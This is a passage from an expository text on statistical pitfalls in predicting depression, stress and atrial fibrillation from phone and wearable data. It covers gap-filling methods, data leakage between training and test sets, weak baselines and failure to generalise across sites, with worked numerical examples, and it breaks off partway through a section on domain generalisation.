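Suppose a woman usually spends 14 hours a day at home. In the second week of a fortnight she becomes depressed and spends 22. Her phone is flat for the first five days of that week, so the study has nine days of data out of 14. Her true average is 18 hours, and the usual methods give these estimates:

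| Method | Estimated hours at home per day |
|---|---|
| Fill with the mean of her recorded days | 15.8 |
| Repeat the last recorded value | 15.1 |
| Draw a straight line across the gap | 16.6 |
| Fill with zero | 10.1 |
| Require at least ten days of data | No estimate; she is left out |

Every filling method hides part of the change, and filling with zero even makes her seem to have gone out more. Repeating the last value would have given exactly 18 if the phone had died one day later, after recording one bad day, so this method's error depends on when the phone died. Filling with the mean also makes her days look more alike than they were, which matters because many models use variability as a feature.

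Developers use these methods because they are quick and easy to reproduce. The software that prepares *EmoPhone* (2026), a collection of phone and wearable data for emotion research, applies several in turn. It draws straight lines across gaps in numerical signals and repeats the last value for categories such as activity type. After computing the features, it replaces any missing numbers with zero. Zero may be right for the number of calls on a day without calls, but a heart rate of zero or a night with no sleep is a false reading that the model can't distinguish from a true one.

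### Multiple imputation

Filling a gap with a single value treats a guess as a measurement. Multiple imputation fills each gap several times and uses the spread of the values to measure the uncertainty. Terhorst and colleagues created 20 complete versions of their data set. In each one, the software predicted a missing day's value from the other variables, found recorded days with similar predictions and used the measured value from one of them. The predictions also accounted for lasting differences between people. The team then averaged each person's 14 days, ran the analysis on each version and combined the results.

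The combination follows a formula known as Rubin's rules. If $\bar{W}$ is the average squared standard error within the $m$ data sets and $B$ is the variance of the estimates between them, the total variance is

$$T = \bar{W} + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

Suppose each analysis gives a standard error of 0.10, so the average squared standard error, $\bar{W}$, is 0.010, and the variance between the estimates, $B$, is 0.004. With 20 data sets, the total variance, $T$, is 0.0142, which gives a standard error of 0.12. An investigator who filled each gap only once would report 0.10, which is too small.

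The method still assumes that data are missing at random. For the woman whose phone battery went flat, it would draw mostly on her ordinary days and again put her average near 16 hours, though with a wider margin of error. Daily mood ratings could help, because the software could use the link between low ratings and long days at home. But in a study like Terhorst and colleagues', the same phone collects the ratings and the sensor data, so a flat battery removes both.

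Investigators can instead check how wrong the assumption would have to be to change their conclusion. In a tipping-point analysis, they make the imputed values steadily worse, say by adding one, two and then three hours at home to every missing day, until the result no longer holds. If only an implausibly large shift overturns the result, the gaps matter little. The heart-failure study's findings held up under this analysis, though its investigators acknowledge that they cannot fully verify the assumption.

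A working product also has to fill gaps for a new user whose diagnosis is unknown. Developers should therefore fit the imputation on training data only, and they must not use the diagnosis label in it.

### Simulating missing GPS tracks

Location data allow a better guess at what is missing, because people move in habitual ways. Barnett and Onnela's method first divides a GPS record into straight movements, called flights, and pauses. If the pauses before and after a gap are within 50 metres of each other, the method fills the gap with a stay at that place. For any other gap, it builds a track from the person's own recorded flights and pauses, favouring those close in time, in place, or in both place and hour of the day. It then adjusts the track to start and end at the recorded positions on either side of the gap.

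A straight line across the gap is the shortest possible route, so it can only underestimate the distance travelled. Simulated tracks wander as real ones do, and repeating the simulation gives a range of estimates for each feature. These ranges aren't fully dependable. In an artificial example designed to break the method's assumptions, the 95% ranges contained the true distance less than 95% of the time.

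Barnett and Onnela tested the method on near-continuous tracks of 855 real outings by 182 people. They deleted ten minutes out of every twelve and tried to recover the mobility features. The best version of the simulation had almost ten times less error than filling the gaps with straight lines. The test left out features such as time at home, which depression models often rely on, because the tracks covered only outings that users had chosen to log.

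The length of each gap can matter as much as the total amount of missing data. In the volunteer's week of data, recording for one minute and pausing for ten generally gave more accurate features than recording for two and pausing for twenty, though both schedules cover the same share of the day. Similarly, in the simplified model of movement that Barnett and Onnela analysed, the average squared error of a simulated track grows in proportion to the length of the gap.

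The method suits planned gaps, which occur regardless of where the person is. Barnett and Onnela warn that it may be inappropriate for people who often turn off the phone or disable GPS. Investigators can identify those people by measuring how much data is missing beyond the planned gaps.

### Using the gap as a feature

If people charge their phones less when they are depressed, missing data is itself evidence of depression. Developers can give a model an extra input that records whether each data source is missing, or how much of it is. *MC-TRCM* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this in a neural network that predicts depression and anxiety scores. When a source such as sleep is missing, the network receives a set of numbers, learned during training, that represents "no sleep data". On 72 test participants, its average error on the 27-point PHQ-9 was 0.18 points lower than that of the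 best simpler model. This gain is small, and it may not come from the handling of missing data, because the network also differed from the simpler models in other ways.

Hospital data provide stronger support. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) tried several methods in models that predict bloodstream infections, and adding indicators of missing data generally worked best. Staff monitor very ill patients more often, so a sparse record tends to belong to a healthier patient. In phone data, a gap could just as well mean that the person is sicker. Wang and colleagues list non-wear, loss of interest in the study, a hospital stay and privacy settings among the possible reasons for a gap.

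The weakness of using gaps as a signal is that their meaning can change suddenly. The hospital study gives the example of a new rule that makes nurses tick a box at every routine check, after which a missing tick no longer provides information about the patient. An operating system update could similarly change what gaps in a phone app's data mean.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 100 are depressed. A three-day gap occurs in 30% of the depressed users and 10% of the others, so flagging everyone with a gap identifies 30 depressed people and 90 others, for a positive predictive value of 25%. Then an update stops the app for three days on 40% of phones, regardless of whether the owner is depressed. Now 58% of the depressed users and 46% of the others have a gap. The same rule flags 472 people, only 12% of whom are depressed, even though the users' health has not changed. A validation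 study completed before the update would not have detected this drop.

### Training on incomplete data

Google's LSM-2 model works without filling in missing data. Xu and colleagues first trained it on unlabelled data, which is called pre-training. Each day of data contains 26 signals, such as heart rate and step count, with one value per minute. The software cuts each signal into ten-minute pieces, for a total of 3,744 a day, and marks the missing ones. The team calls these marks the inherited mask.

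During training, the software also hides some pieces that the watch did record, which is the artificial mask. The model sees only what remains and has to reconstruct the hidden pieces. Its error counts only where the watch recorded a true value, so no invented number ever serves as an input or as a right answer. The hiding follows one of three patterns, chosen at random for each day:

- 80% of all pieces, scattered, to imitate noise
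- all signals for half of the time points, to imitate a watch off the wrist
- half of the signals for the whole day, to imitate sensors that are switched off

The trained model converts the recorded part of a day into a set of numbers, and a simple linear model uses them to predict a condition. Xu and colleagues compared LSM-2 with its predecessor, LSM-1, which learned from data whose gaps had been filled in. On the days as recorded, LSM-2 performed slightly better, raising the AUC from 0.739 to 0.754 for high blood pressure and from 0.743 to 0.758 for anxiety. Participants had reported both conditions themselves, so errors in the labels limit the conclusions either result can support.

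The difference was larger when the team removed more data. In 12 tests, the team deleted one sensor or one part of the day at a time. LSM-2 did better than LSM-1 in 11 of the tests, and its performance dropped 73% less on average. The team scored activity recognition with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. Without the accelerometer, for example, F1 fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for LSM-2 and to 0.14 for LSM-1. LSM-2 still lost more than half of its score because no training method can recover information that the other sensors don't contain.

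Deleting night-time data lowered F1 by about 5% for both high blood pressure and anxiety, while deleting a four-hour daytime window made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues connect this to research on the diagnostic value of night-time signals. However, they defined night as 8 pm to 8 am, so the night test removed three times as much data. Users who charge their watches overnight may still lose the most useful hours.

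The gaps in these tests are more like those from a broken sensor than those left by a depressed user. The team deleted the same hours from everyone, whether or not they had the condition, so the results don't show how well LSM-2 would work if people with anxiety took the watch off on their worst days. The team had also discarded the days with the most missing data before it began.

### Wear time and missed atrial fibrillation

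When a condition comes and goes, an entire episode can fall within a gap in the data. The EQUAL trial, reported in *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026), screened people aged 65 and over for atrial fibrillation. According to ICT&health's *Smartwatches significantly improve detection of atrial fibrillation*, the investigators asked participants to wear the watch for at least 12 hours a day for six months.

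Consider someone who wears a watch for one 12-hour block each day and has a one-hour episode of AF at a random time. The watch captures the whole episode only if it starts in the first 11 hours of the block, which has a probability of 11/24, or 46%. If the person has $k$ such episodes at independent times, the chance of capturing at least one in full is

$$1 - \left(\frac{13}{24}\right)^k$$

This comes to 71% for two episodes, 84% for three and 95% for five. Monitoring over many days can therefore make up for monitoring only part of each day, provided the episodes occur at random times.

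A watch that charges overnight cannot detect atrial fibrillation (AF) in someone whose episodes all come at night, however many they have. If half the patients in a group have AF only during worn hours and the other half only outside them, sensitivity cannot exceed 50%, even after years of monitoring. In such cases the data are missing not at random, which cannot be determined from the total hours worn.

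Longer episodes are easier to catch. If a watch needs $m$ hours of AF to detect an episode lasting $L$ hours, and the person wears it for $W$ hours a day, the probability that it records enough is

$$\frac{W + L - 2m}{24}$$

as long as neither $L$ nor $W$ is shorter than $m$ and the result is no more than 1. With 12 hours of wear and one hour needed, the probability is 46% for a one-hour episode, 67% for a six-hour one and 92% for a 12-hour one.

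In Find-AF2 Watch, the trial in stroke patients that Uhe discussed in November 2026, sensitivity for atrial fibrillation (AF) depended on episode length and wear time. The patients already had implanted heart monitors, which record AF whether or not a watch is worn, so the investigators could count episodes that occurred during gaps in the watch data. A comparison limited to worn hours would leave those episodes out. Less frequent charging was associated with longer wear and better detection.

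CenterWatch's *SmartWatch-driven AF Detection in Stroke Patients*, a copy of the trial's registration, reports that the Apple Watch's battery lasted 18 hours and needed daily charging, while the PulseOn's lasted more than two weeks. Even so, the investigators found no significant difference between the two devices, though with only 60 patients randomised, they could easily have missed a moderate one. The link with charging is also only a correlation, since patients who keep a device on for days may be more careful in other ways.

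The registration also shows why 46% is probably too high for a one-hour episode. The Apple Watch checks the pulse about once an hour, checks more often after an irregular reading, and notifies the wearer only after several readings in a row confirm the irregularity, so a short episode could end before the watch confirms it. Missing a short episode may not matter much, since Uhe suggests that longer episodes may be the clinically important ones, but doctors do not yet know how much AF justifies treatment after a stroke.

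### What a study should report

Shen and colleagues' review found that few studies report even the total amount of missing data. The total is not enough, because 30% missing could mean that everyone lost several hours a day or that nearly a third of the participants supplied nothing. Readers need to know how the amount of data varied across participants, separately for each sensor and for day and night, with planned gaps distinguished from unplanned ones.

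They also need a count of everyone excluded at each step and the reason, along with the excluded people's symptoms or diagnoses where the investigators have them. Performance should then appear by level of coverage. In this invented example, 300 people enrol and 50 of them have the condition:

| Share of hours recorded | People | With the condition | Correctly flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
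| 70% or more | 150 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 40% to 69% | 80 | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| Under 40% | 70 | 20 | No score given | None |

A paper that dropped the bottom row would report a sensitivity of 23 out of 30, or 77%. But the model detected only 23 of the 50 enrolled people who had the condition, or 46%. Both figures are correct, but a clinic that plans to offer the model to every patient should use 46%.

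## Dividing the data so that the test matches the use

After dealing with gaps in the data, researchers hold back part of it to test the model, and which part they choose determines what the test measures. They can estimate how well the model would work for a new user by holding back all the data from some people, or for a user who has already supplied data by holding back that person's later weeks. Many studies hold back records at random, which matches neither use and usually gives the highest score.

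### A model that only recognises people

Suppose 20 people each wear a watch for 50 days, which gives 1,000 daily records. Ten of the people are depressed throughout and ten are never depressed. Suppose also that the model has learned no signs of depression but can tell the people apart very well by their routines, because one runs at 6 am and another works nights.

A record-wise split divides the 1,000 records at random, say 800 for training and 200 for testing, so each person has about 40 days in the training set and 10 in the test set. For each test day, the model finds the person whose training days look most similar and returns that person's label, which gives a score close to 100%.

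A subject-wise split puts all of a person's records in either the training set or the test set. If the investigators train on 16 people and test on the other four, the model can only match each test person to the most similar person in the training set. It is therefore right about half the time, which is no better than chance, and it would do equally poorly on a new patient.

Researchers call this shortcut identity confounding. The model doesn't need names or ID numbers, because sensor data alone can identify people. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, a classifier trained on some of each child's movements identified with 100% accuracy which child had made the others.

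### How much the split changes the score

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, measured the effect on a public data set in which 30 people carried a phone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and going up and down stairs. With a record-wise split, a random forest misclassified about 2% of the records, even when the data came from only two people. With a subject-wise split, it misclassified 27% with two people and 7% to 9% with all 30. Everyone had done all six activities, so recognising a person did not reveal which activity they were doing. The record-wise model presumably did better because its training data included examples of each test person walking and sitting.

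The team also simulated patients and healthy people so they could compare each method's estimate with the model's true error on new simulated people. The subject-wise estimate stayed close to the true error, while the record-wise estimate was far too low. The gap narrowed as the number of people rose from 4 to 32, because people are harder to tell apart in a larger group.

Saeb and colleagues then reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearables to predict clinical outcomes. Of these, 28 split their data by record and 34 by subject. The median error was 5.6% in the record-wise papers and 13.0% in the subject-wise ones. The papers covered different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference. Other researchers cited the two groups about equally often.

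Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen (2026), in *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings*, reviewed 34 studies that estimated stress in daily life. Of the 28 to which the question applied, 13 still did not address the risk of having the same person in both the training and test sets. A proper split doesn't guarantee a believable result. Two of the 34 studies reported 100% accuracy. The reviewers found no obvious leakage in one of them, but its daily-life data came from three people over two days.

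Papers often leave it unclear how the data were divided. "Ten-fold cross-validation" only means that the investigators divided the data into ten parts. Shen and colleagues found some form of k-fold validation in 19 of their 42 studies. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* (2026) describes two studies that pooled all participants' days and divided them at random, one that held out whole participants, and one that did not report whether it kept each person's data together.

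### The case against always splitting by person

Max Little, a mathematician who had reviewed Saeb and colleagues' paper for the journal, disagreed with its advice. He explained his objections in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, where a second reviewer and the original team also gave their views.

Little argued that each person's data form a separate cluster, so a subject-wise split trains the model on some clusters and tests it on others. This can violate cross-validation's assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. A low subject-wise score might therefore mean only that the training set lacked part of the pattern. He also noted that splitting by person leaves other confounds in place. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can detect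 age instead of illness and still score well on a subject-wise test.

The mismatch Little describes is real, but it also arises when a clinic sees a new patient, so the clinic needs the lower score. The way to raise that score is to train on more people. Little is also right about age, and a subject-wise split does not protect against the problem he describes.

The second reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, agreed that a diagnostic model needs testing on new people, but warned against leaving out one person at a time. He recommended repeated splits that each hold back 10% to 20% of the data. Leaving out one person at a time can give odd results, as in the 20-person example. When investigators hold out one depressed person, the remaining 19 include nine who are depressed and ten who are not. A model that has learned nothing and always predicts the more common label will be wrong about that person, and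 about every other person in turn, so it scores 0% instead of 50%.

Saeb's team stood by their advice for diagnosis and said they would like to bet against the shares of any start-up that relied on record-wise results.

### Testing for identity confounding

Little suggested running both splits and investigating if the scores differ. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, developed a test that measures how much of a record-wise score comes from recognising people:

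1. Split the records at random, so that each person has some in both sets.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses between people, giving all of a person's records the same new label.
3. Train the model on the shuffled labels and score it on the test set.
4. Repeat the shuffling, training and scoring many times.

Shuffling destroys any link between the sensor data and the disease, but each person still has the same label in the training and test sets. The model can therefore beat an AUC of 0.5 only by recognising people. In the 20-person example, scores would stay near 100% after shuffling.

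The team applied the test to mPower, a phone study of Parkinson's disease. For voice recordings from 22 men, the shuffled AUCs centred on 0.95. The AUC with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of them, so the model had learned little or nothing about Parkinson's. For a finger-tapping task, also in 22 men, the AUC with the true diagnoses was higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, which suggests that tapping carried some information about the disease. With up to 240 people for voice and 290 for tapping, the shuffled AUCs were lower but still above 0.5. The larger groups also included people with as few as 10 recordings, compared with at least 100 in the small groups, and having fewer recordings would itself make individuals harder to recognise.

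The method requires each person to have a single label throughout, so it doesn't directly suit a study in which people move in and out of depression. It also can't estimate how well the model would do with new people. Investigators still need a subject-wise split for that.

### When to split by time

Some products are meant to follow a patient who has already supplied weeks of sensor data and symptom ratings. Testing such a product on people whose data it has never seen would be unfair, since in use it will always have the patient's own history to learn from. The right test is to train the model on a patient's earlier data and check how well it predicts their later symptoms.

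| Intended use | Train on | Test on |
|---|---|---|
| Detect depression in a new person | Other people | People held out entirely |
| Follow a known patient | The patient's earlier days | The same patient's later days |
| Follow new patients after a settling-in period | Other people, plus the new patient's first weeks | The new patient's later weeks |
| Use the model at a new clinic | Some clinics | A clinic held out entirely |

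A random split is wrong even when all the data come from one person. If Tuesday is in the test set and Monday and Wednesday are in the training set, the model can predict Tuesday's mood from the days on either side, but in real use it would not yet have Wednesday's data.

Schreynemackers, Leimhofer and colleagues (2026) ran a careful version of this test in *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*. Fifteen adults with recurrent depression rated two core symptoms every evening for up to a year. For each of the 11 who supplied enough data, the team trained a separate model on at least 60 days and tested it on up to 30 days that followed. They filled gaps and scaled features using only the training days. The models were judged by whether they beat a baseline that always predicted the person's average score in the training period.

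The linear models beat that average in 8 of the 11 people, by 0.05 to 1.23 points on a scale from 0 to 20. The team had planned to require an average error below one point and an $R^2$ (the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for) of at least 0.30. The models didn't meet both criteria for any participant, so the team instead tested statistically whether each model beat the average. The models also used daily voice recordings that participants had to make, as well as the calendar, so the improvement can't be attributed to passive sensing alone.

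These results apply to people who will rate their symptoms for two months before the product starts to work. *Vision-Based Facial Analysis for Screening and Symptom Estimation of Mental Health Conditions* (2026) recommends testing a monitoring model on future sessions, and also on people held out of training if the developers intend it for new users.

### Other leaks

*Overlapping windows.* Features computed from daily data can overlap, as the stretches of movement did in the ADAM-sense study. If a feature is the average of the past 14 days, its values for days 60 and 61 share 13 days of data. A split in time order therefore needs a gap between the training and test data. If training ends on day 60, testing should start on day 74, the first day whose window contains no training data. *From Biosignals to Bedside* (2026) recommends splitting by subject by default and stating explicit rules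 against overlap.

Sharma and colleagues describe studies that estimated a day's stress using data from the day before, the day itself and the day after. That might be acceptable for research on past stress, but a phone that sends alerts on the same day won't have the next day's data.

Many models need features on a common scale, so developers subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. If they calculate these from everyone's data before splitting it, the test participants' data influences the training. The effect is often small, but it can be larger when developers scale each person's data by that person's average over the whole study, because a new user has no such average yet.

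Selecting features before splitting the data can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a study of 60 people, half of them depressed, computes 400 features that are all noise. By luck, about ten of them will correlate with depression at 0.29 or more in either direction. If the investigators pick those ten using all 60 people and then run cross-validation, the model will score well above chance, because the selection used data from the people in each test fold. The investigators should repeat the selection inside each fold, using only that fold's training data.

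When relapses are rare, developers often copy the relapse days so that the model trains on more of them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 days are relapse days, and developers copy those until there are 900 of each kind. If they then split the data at random, almost every relapse day in the test set has an exact duplicate in the training set. Half the days in the test set are also relapse days, when the true share is one in ten. A model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would have a positive predictive value of 80% on that test set but only 31% in real use. Developers should split the data first and copy relapse days only within the training set.

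Developers who try many settings and keep the one that scores best on the test set will tend to overstate its accuracy. If they compare 20 useless models, each with a true accuracy of 50%, on the same 60 people, the best will score about 62% by luck (assuming the models' errors are unrelated). The usual remedy is nested cross-validation, in which developers choose settings by splitting the training data again and use the test data only once. Saeb's team acknowledged in their reply to Little that developers who know a small data set well may still make choices that suit it. The team suggested locking away the test data at the start or running a preregistered replication.

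The best measurements of these effects come from a neighbouring field. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, built models with and without leaks on three public sets of brain-wave recordings. Splitting by short segment instead of by person raised accuracy by 4 to 33 percentage points. Pre-training on a large collection of other recordings did not prevent this inflation. On one set, a pre-trained model's accuracy fell from 89% to 59% when the data were split by person.

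Selecting features before splitting the data added 7 to 10 points when the researchers kept only ten features and had one row of data per person. It made almost no difference when they kept half of about 400 features and had many rows per person. Stricter selection from a smaller sample can pick up more chance patterns.

Leaks like these are hard to rule out from a published paper. Caragață, Hnatiuc and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring*, reviewed 71 studies with a median sample of 67 people. About 35% of the longitudinal papers on depression or anxiety did not make clear whether the researchers processed features separately for the training and test sets. Eight studies selected features on the full data set. The papers in the 35% did not necessarily have leaks, because some of the processing may have been harmless. For example, computing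 heart rate variability from a single recording uses no information from anyone else.

### Beating the personal average

A study with no leaks can still mislead if it compares the model with too weak a rival. Suppose depression scores in a study have a variance of 25, of which 20 comes from lasting differences between people and 5 from each person's ups and downs. A "model" that always predicts each person's own average removes the first part completely and leaves the second untouched:

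$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{5}{25} = 0.80$$

The predictions have a high correlation with the true scores (0.89), but each person's prediction is the same every week, so it can't show when that person has a good or bad week.

The same arithmetic gives a fairer score for a real model. If $B$ is the share of variance that lies between people, the share of within-person variation that the model explains is

$$\frac{R^2 - B}{1 - B}$$

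With $B$ at 0.80, a model with an $R^2$ of 0.82 explains only 10% of the ups and downs.

These numbers are realistic. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, report that personal averages can explain over 80% of the variance in some mood measures. They tried to predict daily stress and happiness from phone location in two public data sets, using 15 students from StudentLife and 31 people from a study called Friends and Family. They measured "user lift", the personal baseline's error minus the model's error. For yes-or-no predictions, the baseline guessed each person's most common state:

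| Prediction | Error of personal baseline | Error of model | User lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, StudentLife | 29.2% | 29.1% | 0.1 |
| Happiness, Friends and Family | 16.5% | 18.7% | −2.2 |
| Stress, Friends and Family | 25.2% | 23.4% | 1.8 |

None of the lifts was significantly above zero. When the team predicted the level of stress or happiness instead, the models did about 2% to 4% worse than the personal average. That shortfall may be an artefact, because the average included the day being predicted, while the model was fitted without it. With 30 days per person, this alone would give the baseline an advantage of about 3%. Even so, the models did not usefully improve on the average.

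The data came from small groups of people who were not psychiatric patients, and patients' moods may vary more. But the team also reviewed similar studies, and about 77% did not report a personal baseline, so readers can't tell whether the models in those studies detected any change.

Moods carry over from one day to the next, so a simple prediction from recent moods can be harder to beat than a personal average. Asselbergs, Ruwaard and colleagues (2016), in *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood*, also compared their phone models with predictions from the last two days' ratings. According to DeMasi and colleagues, the phone models were no better than a naive model based on past moods.

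Studies that predict change need a baseline too. *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.74 for predicting how depression scores would change over two weeks, but the models did substantially worse without the starting scores. People who start with an unusually high score tend to score lower the next time anyway, so researchers should compare such a model with one that uses only the starting score.

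### A model that recognises the clinic

The identity shortcut can also apply to recruitment sites. Hehlmann, Tutunji and colleagues (2026), in *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples*, combined two weeks of Garmin watch data from 187 students in the Netherlands and 95 outpatients at a German clinic. They defined depression as a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, correctly split the data by person, and reached an AUC of 0.82 on the test set.

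But 82 of the 95 outpatients were depressed, compared with 47 of the 187 students. Calling every outpatient depressed and every student well, without any watch data, would be right for 222 of the 282 people, or 79%. On the 85 people in the test set, the team's model that used only whether someone was an outpatient or a student had an AUC of 0.78 and classified 68 correctly. The watch model classified 67 correctly. A model that used both had an AUC of 0.85.

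The watch model did find more of the depressed people, 27 of 37 compared with 24, at the cost of more false alarms. (The paper's sensitivity of 83% and specificity of 73% treat being well as the condition. By the usual definition, the watch model's sensitivity was 73% and its specificity 83%.)

The two groups differed in several ways that a watch could detect. The outpatients were older, with an average age of 30 compared with 24, although the team had tried to match the groups by age. The depressed people woke at about 7:15 on average and the others at about 8:30. Early waking can be a symptom of depression, but students may also get up later than other people. When the team controlled for age, the AUC fell to 0.71, and the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. The preprint *Using Wearable Data to Detect Depression in a Cross-Population Study* describes its main limitation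 as the risk that the model partly separates the two groups instead of identifying depression.

Hehlmann and colleagues also shuffled the depression labels in the training set 500 times and found that the real model beat chance. They don't mention restricting the shuffle by site, and an unrestricted shuffle also breaks the link between depression and site, so the model may have beaten chance just by recognising the site. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* describes a better version, in which investigators shuffle labels only within each site. Each site then keeps its own rate of depression, so the shuffled scores show how well a model can do from site alone. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, offers a related test of whether a trained model's predictions depend on a given confounder.

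The simplest check is to report the AUC separately for students and for outpatients, since a model that only distinguishes between the sites would score about 0.5 in each group. Training on one group and testing on the other would be a stricter test, but the team judged the groups too unbalanced for it.

### What a test on 60 people can establish

If a model classifies 48 of 60 new people correctly, its accuracy is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 88%. If a third of the group is depressed, a model that labels everyone as not depressed is about 67% accurate. The tested model could be barely better than that, or it could be good enough to consider for a clinic.

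Sensitivity is even less certain when the condition is rare. If 6 of the 60 people have it and the model finds 5, the sensitivity is 83%, but the interval runs from 44% to 97%. The interval for Schreynemackers and colleagues' 8 successes in 11 people is similarly wide, from 43% to 90%.

Collecting more days from the same people helps less than it seems to. Suppose the 60 people supply 50 days each and the model classifies 80% of the 3,000 days correctly. Treated as independent, those days would give a margin of error of only 1.4 points. But a model that misjudges someone on Monday will probably misjudge them on Tuesday. If $m$ is the number of days per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's errors on different days for the same person, the number of independent observations is roughly

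$$\frac{60m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If 60 people contribute 50 days each and the correlation between days from the same person is 0.5, the 3,000 days provide about as much information as 118 independent days, and the margin of error is about 7 points. Investigators can account for this correlation by resampling people, keeping each person's days together, when they calculate the confidence interval. *Subject-Level Classification of Osteonecrosis of the Femoral Head* (2026) did this with repeated strides from wearable sensors.

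To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points, a study needs about 246 people who have the condition. If one person in ten has it, the study needs to test the model on about 2,460 people whose data weren't used to train it.

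## Testing on other people, places and years

A subject-wise split tests a model on new people from the same study. They usually live in the same town, use the same app and take part in the same months as the people in the training set. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the model would work at another clinic or in another year. Testing that requires external validation.

### How a sound model fails elsewhere

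Suppose a model flags students who spend more than 16 hours a day at home. At the university where researchers built it, depressed students average 17 hours and the others 14, with a standard deviation of two hours in each group. The model has a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 84%. If 200 of 1,000 students are depressed, 52% of those it flags are depressed.

In winter, everyone stays at home two hours longer. Sensitivity rises to 93%, but specificity falls to 50% and the positive predictive value to 32%. The AUC remains 0.86 because depressed students still spend more time at home than the others by the same margin. A new phone that overestimates time at home or a change of timetable would have the same effect. Developers can correct for the two-hour shift by raising the threshold to 18 hours.

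At a university where only 5% of students are depressed, the original rule would have a positive predictive value of 19%, even if students behaved exactly as they did at the first university.

A change in the link between behaviour and illness is harder to fix. Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models*, collected mood reports from students in eight countries. In the UK, students were alone for 87% of their negative reports and 68% of the others. In China and Denmark the pattern was reversed, and students were alone more often when their mood was positive. A model that learned the UK pattern would rank Danish moods in the wrong order, and no change of threshold could correct that. (Only 24 Danish and 41 Chinese students took part, so chance may account for some of the reversal.)

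### Repeating the method in a mixed population

Researchers can check a published result by repeating the whole training procedure in a different group. Müller, Chen and colleagues did this in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* (2021), with 57 students at a university in the north-eastern United States and 5,262 people across the country, all of whom used the same mood-tracking app for two weeks. They trained separate models in each group to detect at least mild depression from 170 features of GPS data, such as time at home and regularity of movement.

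The best type of model had an AUC of 0.82 among the students and 0.57 among the app users. Demographic information alone, without GPS data, gave 0.59 among the app users.

The student result is imprecise. If about half of the 57 students were depressed, the 95% confidence interval for their AUC would run from roughly 0.71 to 0.93. The low end is still well above 0.57, so the small sample probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Adding demographic and step data lowered the students' AUC to 0.72, a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data.

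The groups also differed in how people joined. The students were paid volunteers, while the app users had chosen to track their mood. App users without depression may therefore have had more symptoms than other healthy people, which would make them harder to distinguish from users with depression.

Müller and colleagues tried several ways to improve the predictions in the larger group. Neither restricting the analysis to people with more GPS data nor grouping people by how they moved reliably helped. Training a separate model for each demographic group, such as women aged 16 to 25, gave AUCs from 0.35 to 0.65, with an average of 0.52. The team suggests that students at one university are similar in age and share a timetable and a campus, so a student who stays at home stands out, whereas people in the general population stay at home for many reasons.

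### Four groups of students in GLOBEM

Müller and colleagues retrained their models in each group, so they tested a method, not a finished model. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested both in *GLOBEM*. They combined data from two US universities that each ran a ten-week study in spring 2018 and another in spring 2019. The four data sets cover 155, 218, 93 and 152 students. Some took part in both years, but the data still cover more than 500 different people.

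The team used the location, phone use, activity and sleep features available in all four studies. One university measured activity and sleep with a Fitbit, while the other inferred them from the phone. The main task was to detect whether a student had at least mild depressive symptoms each week, usually as measured by a four-item PHQ. The share of students with such symptoms ranged from 36% to 50% across the data sets. One data set lacked the PHQ, so the team estimated its weekly labels from two mood questions, using a rule that had matched the PHQ label about 75% of the time in another data set.

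A small model trained on data from 50 students identified which of the four data sets a new student came from with 97% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. Rescaling each student's features to that student's own usual range lowered the accuracy to 68%. A depression model can also learn these differences between data sets, which are useless on a campus it has never seen.

Xu and colleagues rebuilt nine published depression algorithms and first tested them within each data set, on students whose data had not been used for training. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and is 50% by chance. The best algorithm reached 75% for depression at the end of term, but none reached 60% for weekly depression. The weekly results were about 23 points lower on average than those in the original papers. For example, the weekly model from the 2018 Dartmouth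 study originally reached an AUC of 0.81, while the rebuilt version had a balanced accuracy of 51%.

Some of this drop comes from rebuilding the algorithms. The original code was often unavailable, and the team had to leave out sensors that the four studies did not share, such as Bluetooth and audio. Two algorithms from earlier work on some of the same data lost about seven points, mostly because of missing features. But two others lost more than 20 points even though the team had every feature those algorithms needed.

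### What domain generalisation tries to do

Xu and colleagues next trained each model on three data sets and tested it on the fourth. For the best of the nine algorithms, balanced accuracy on the weekly task fell from about 59% within a data set to 52% on a new one. (A summary in the paper sets 0.749 for this algorithm beside its AUC of 0.541 on new data sets. The 0.749 is a balanced accuracy for end-of-term depression, so the apparent fall of 21 points is not a like-for-like comparison.)

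The team also tried eight methods from machine learning, most of them designed for domain generalisation. A domain is a source of data, such as one university or one person. The aim is to train on several domains and do well on a new one without seeing any of its data. The methods attempt this in different ways:

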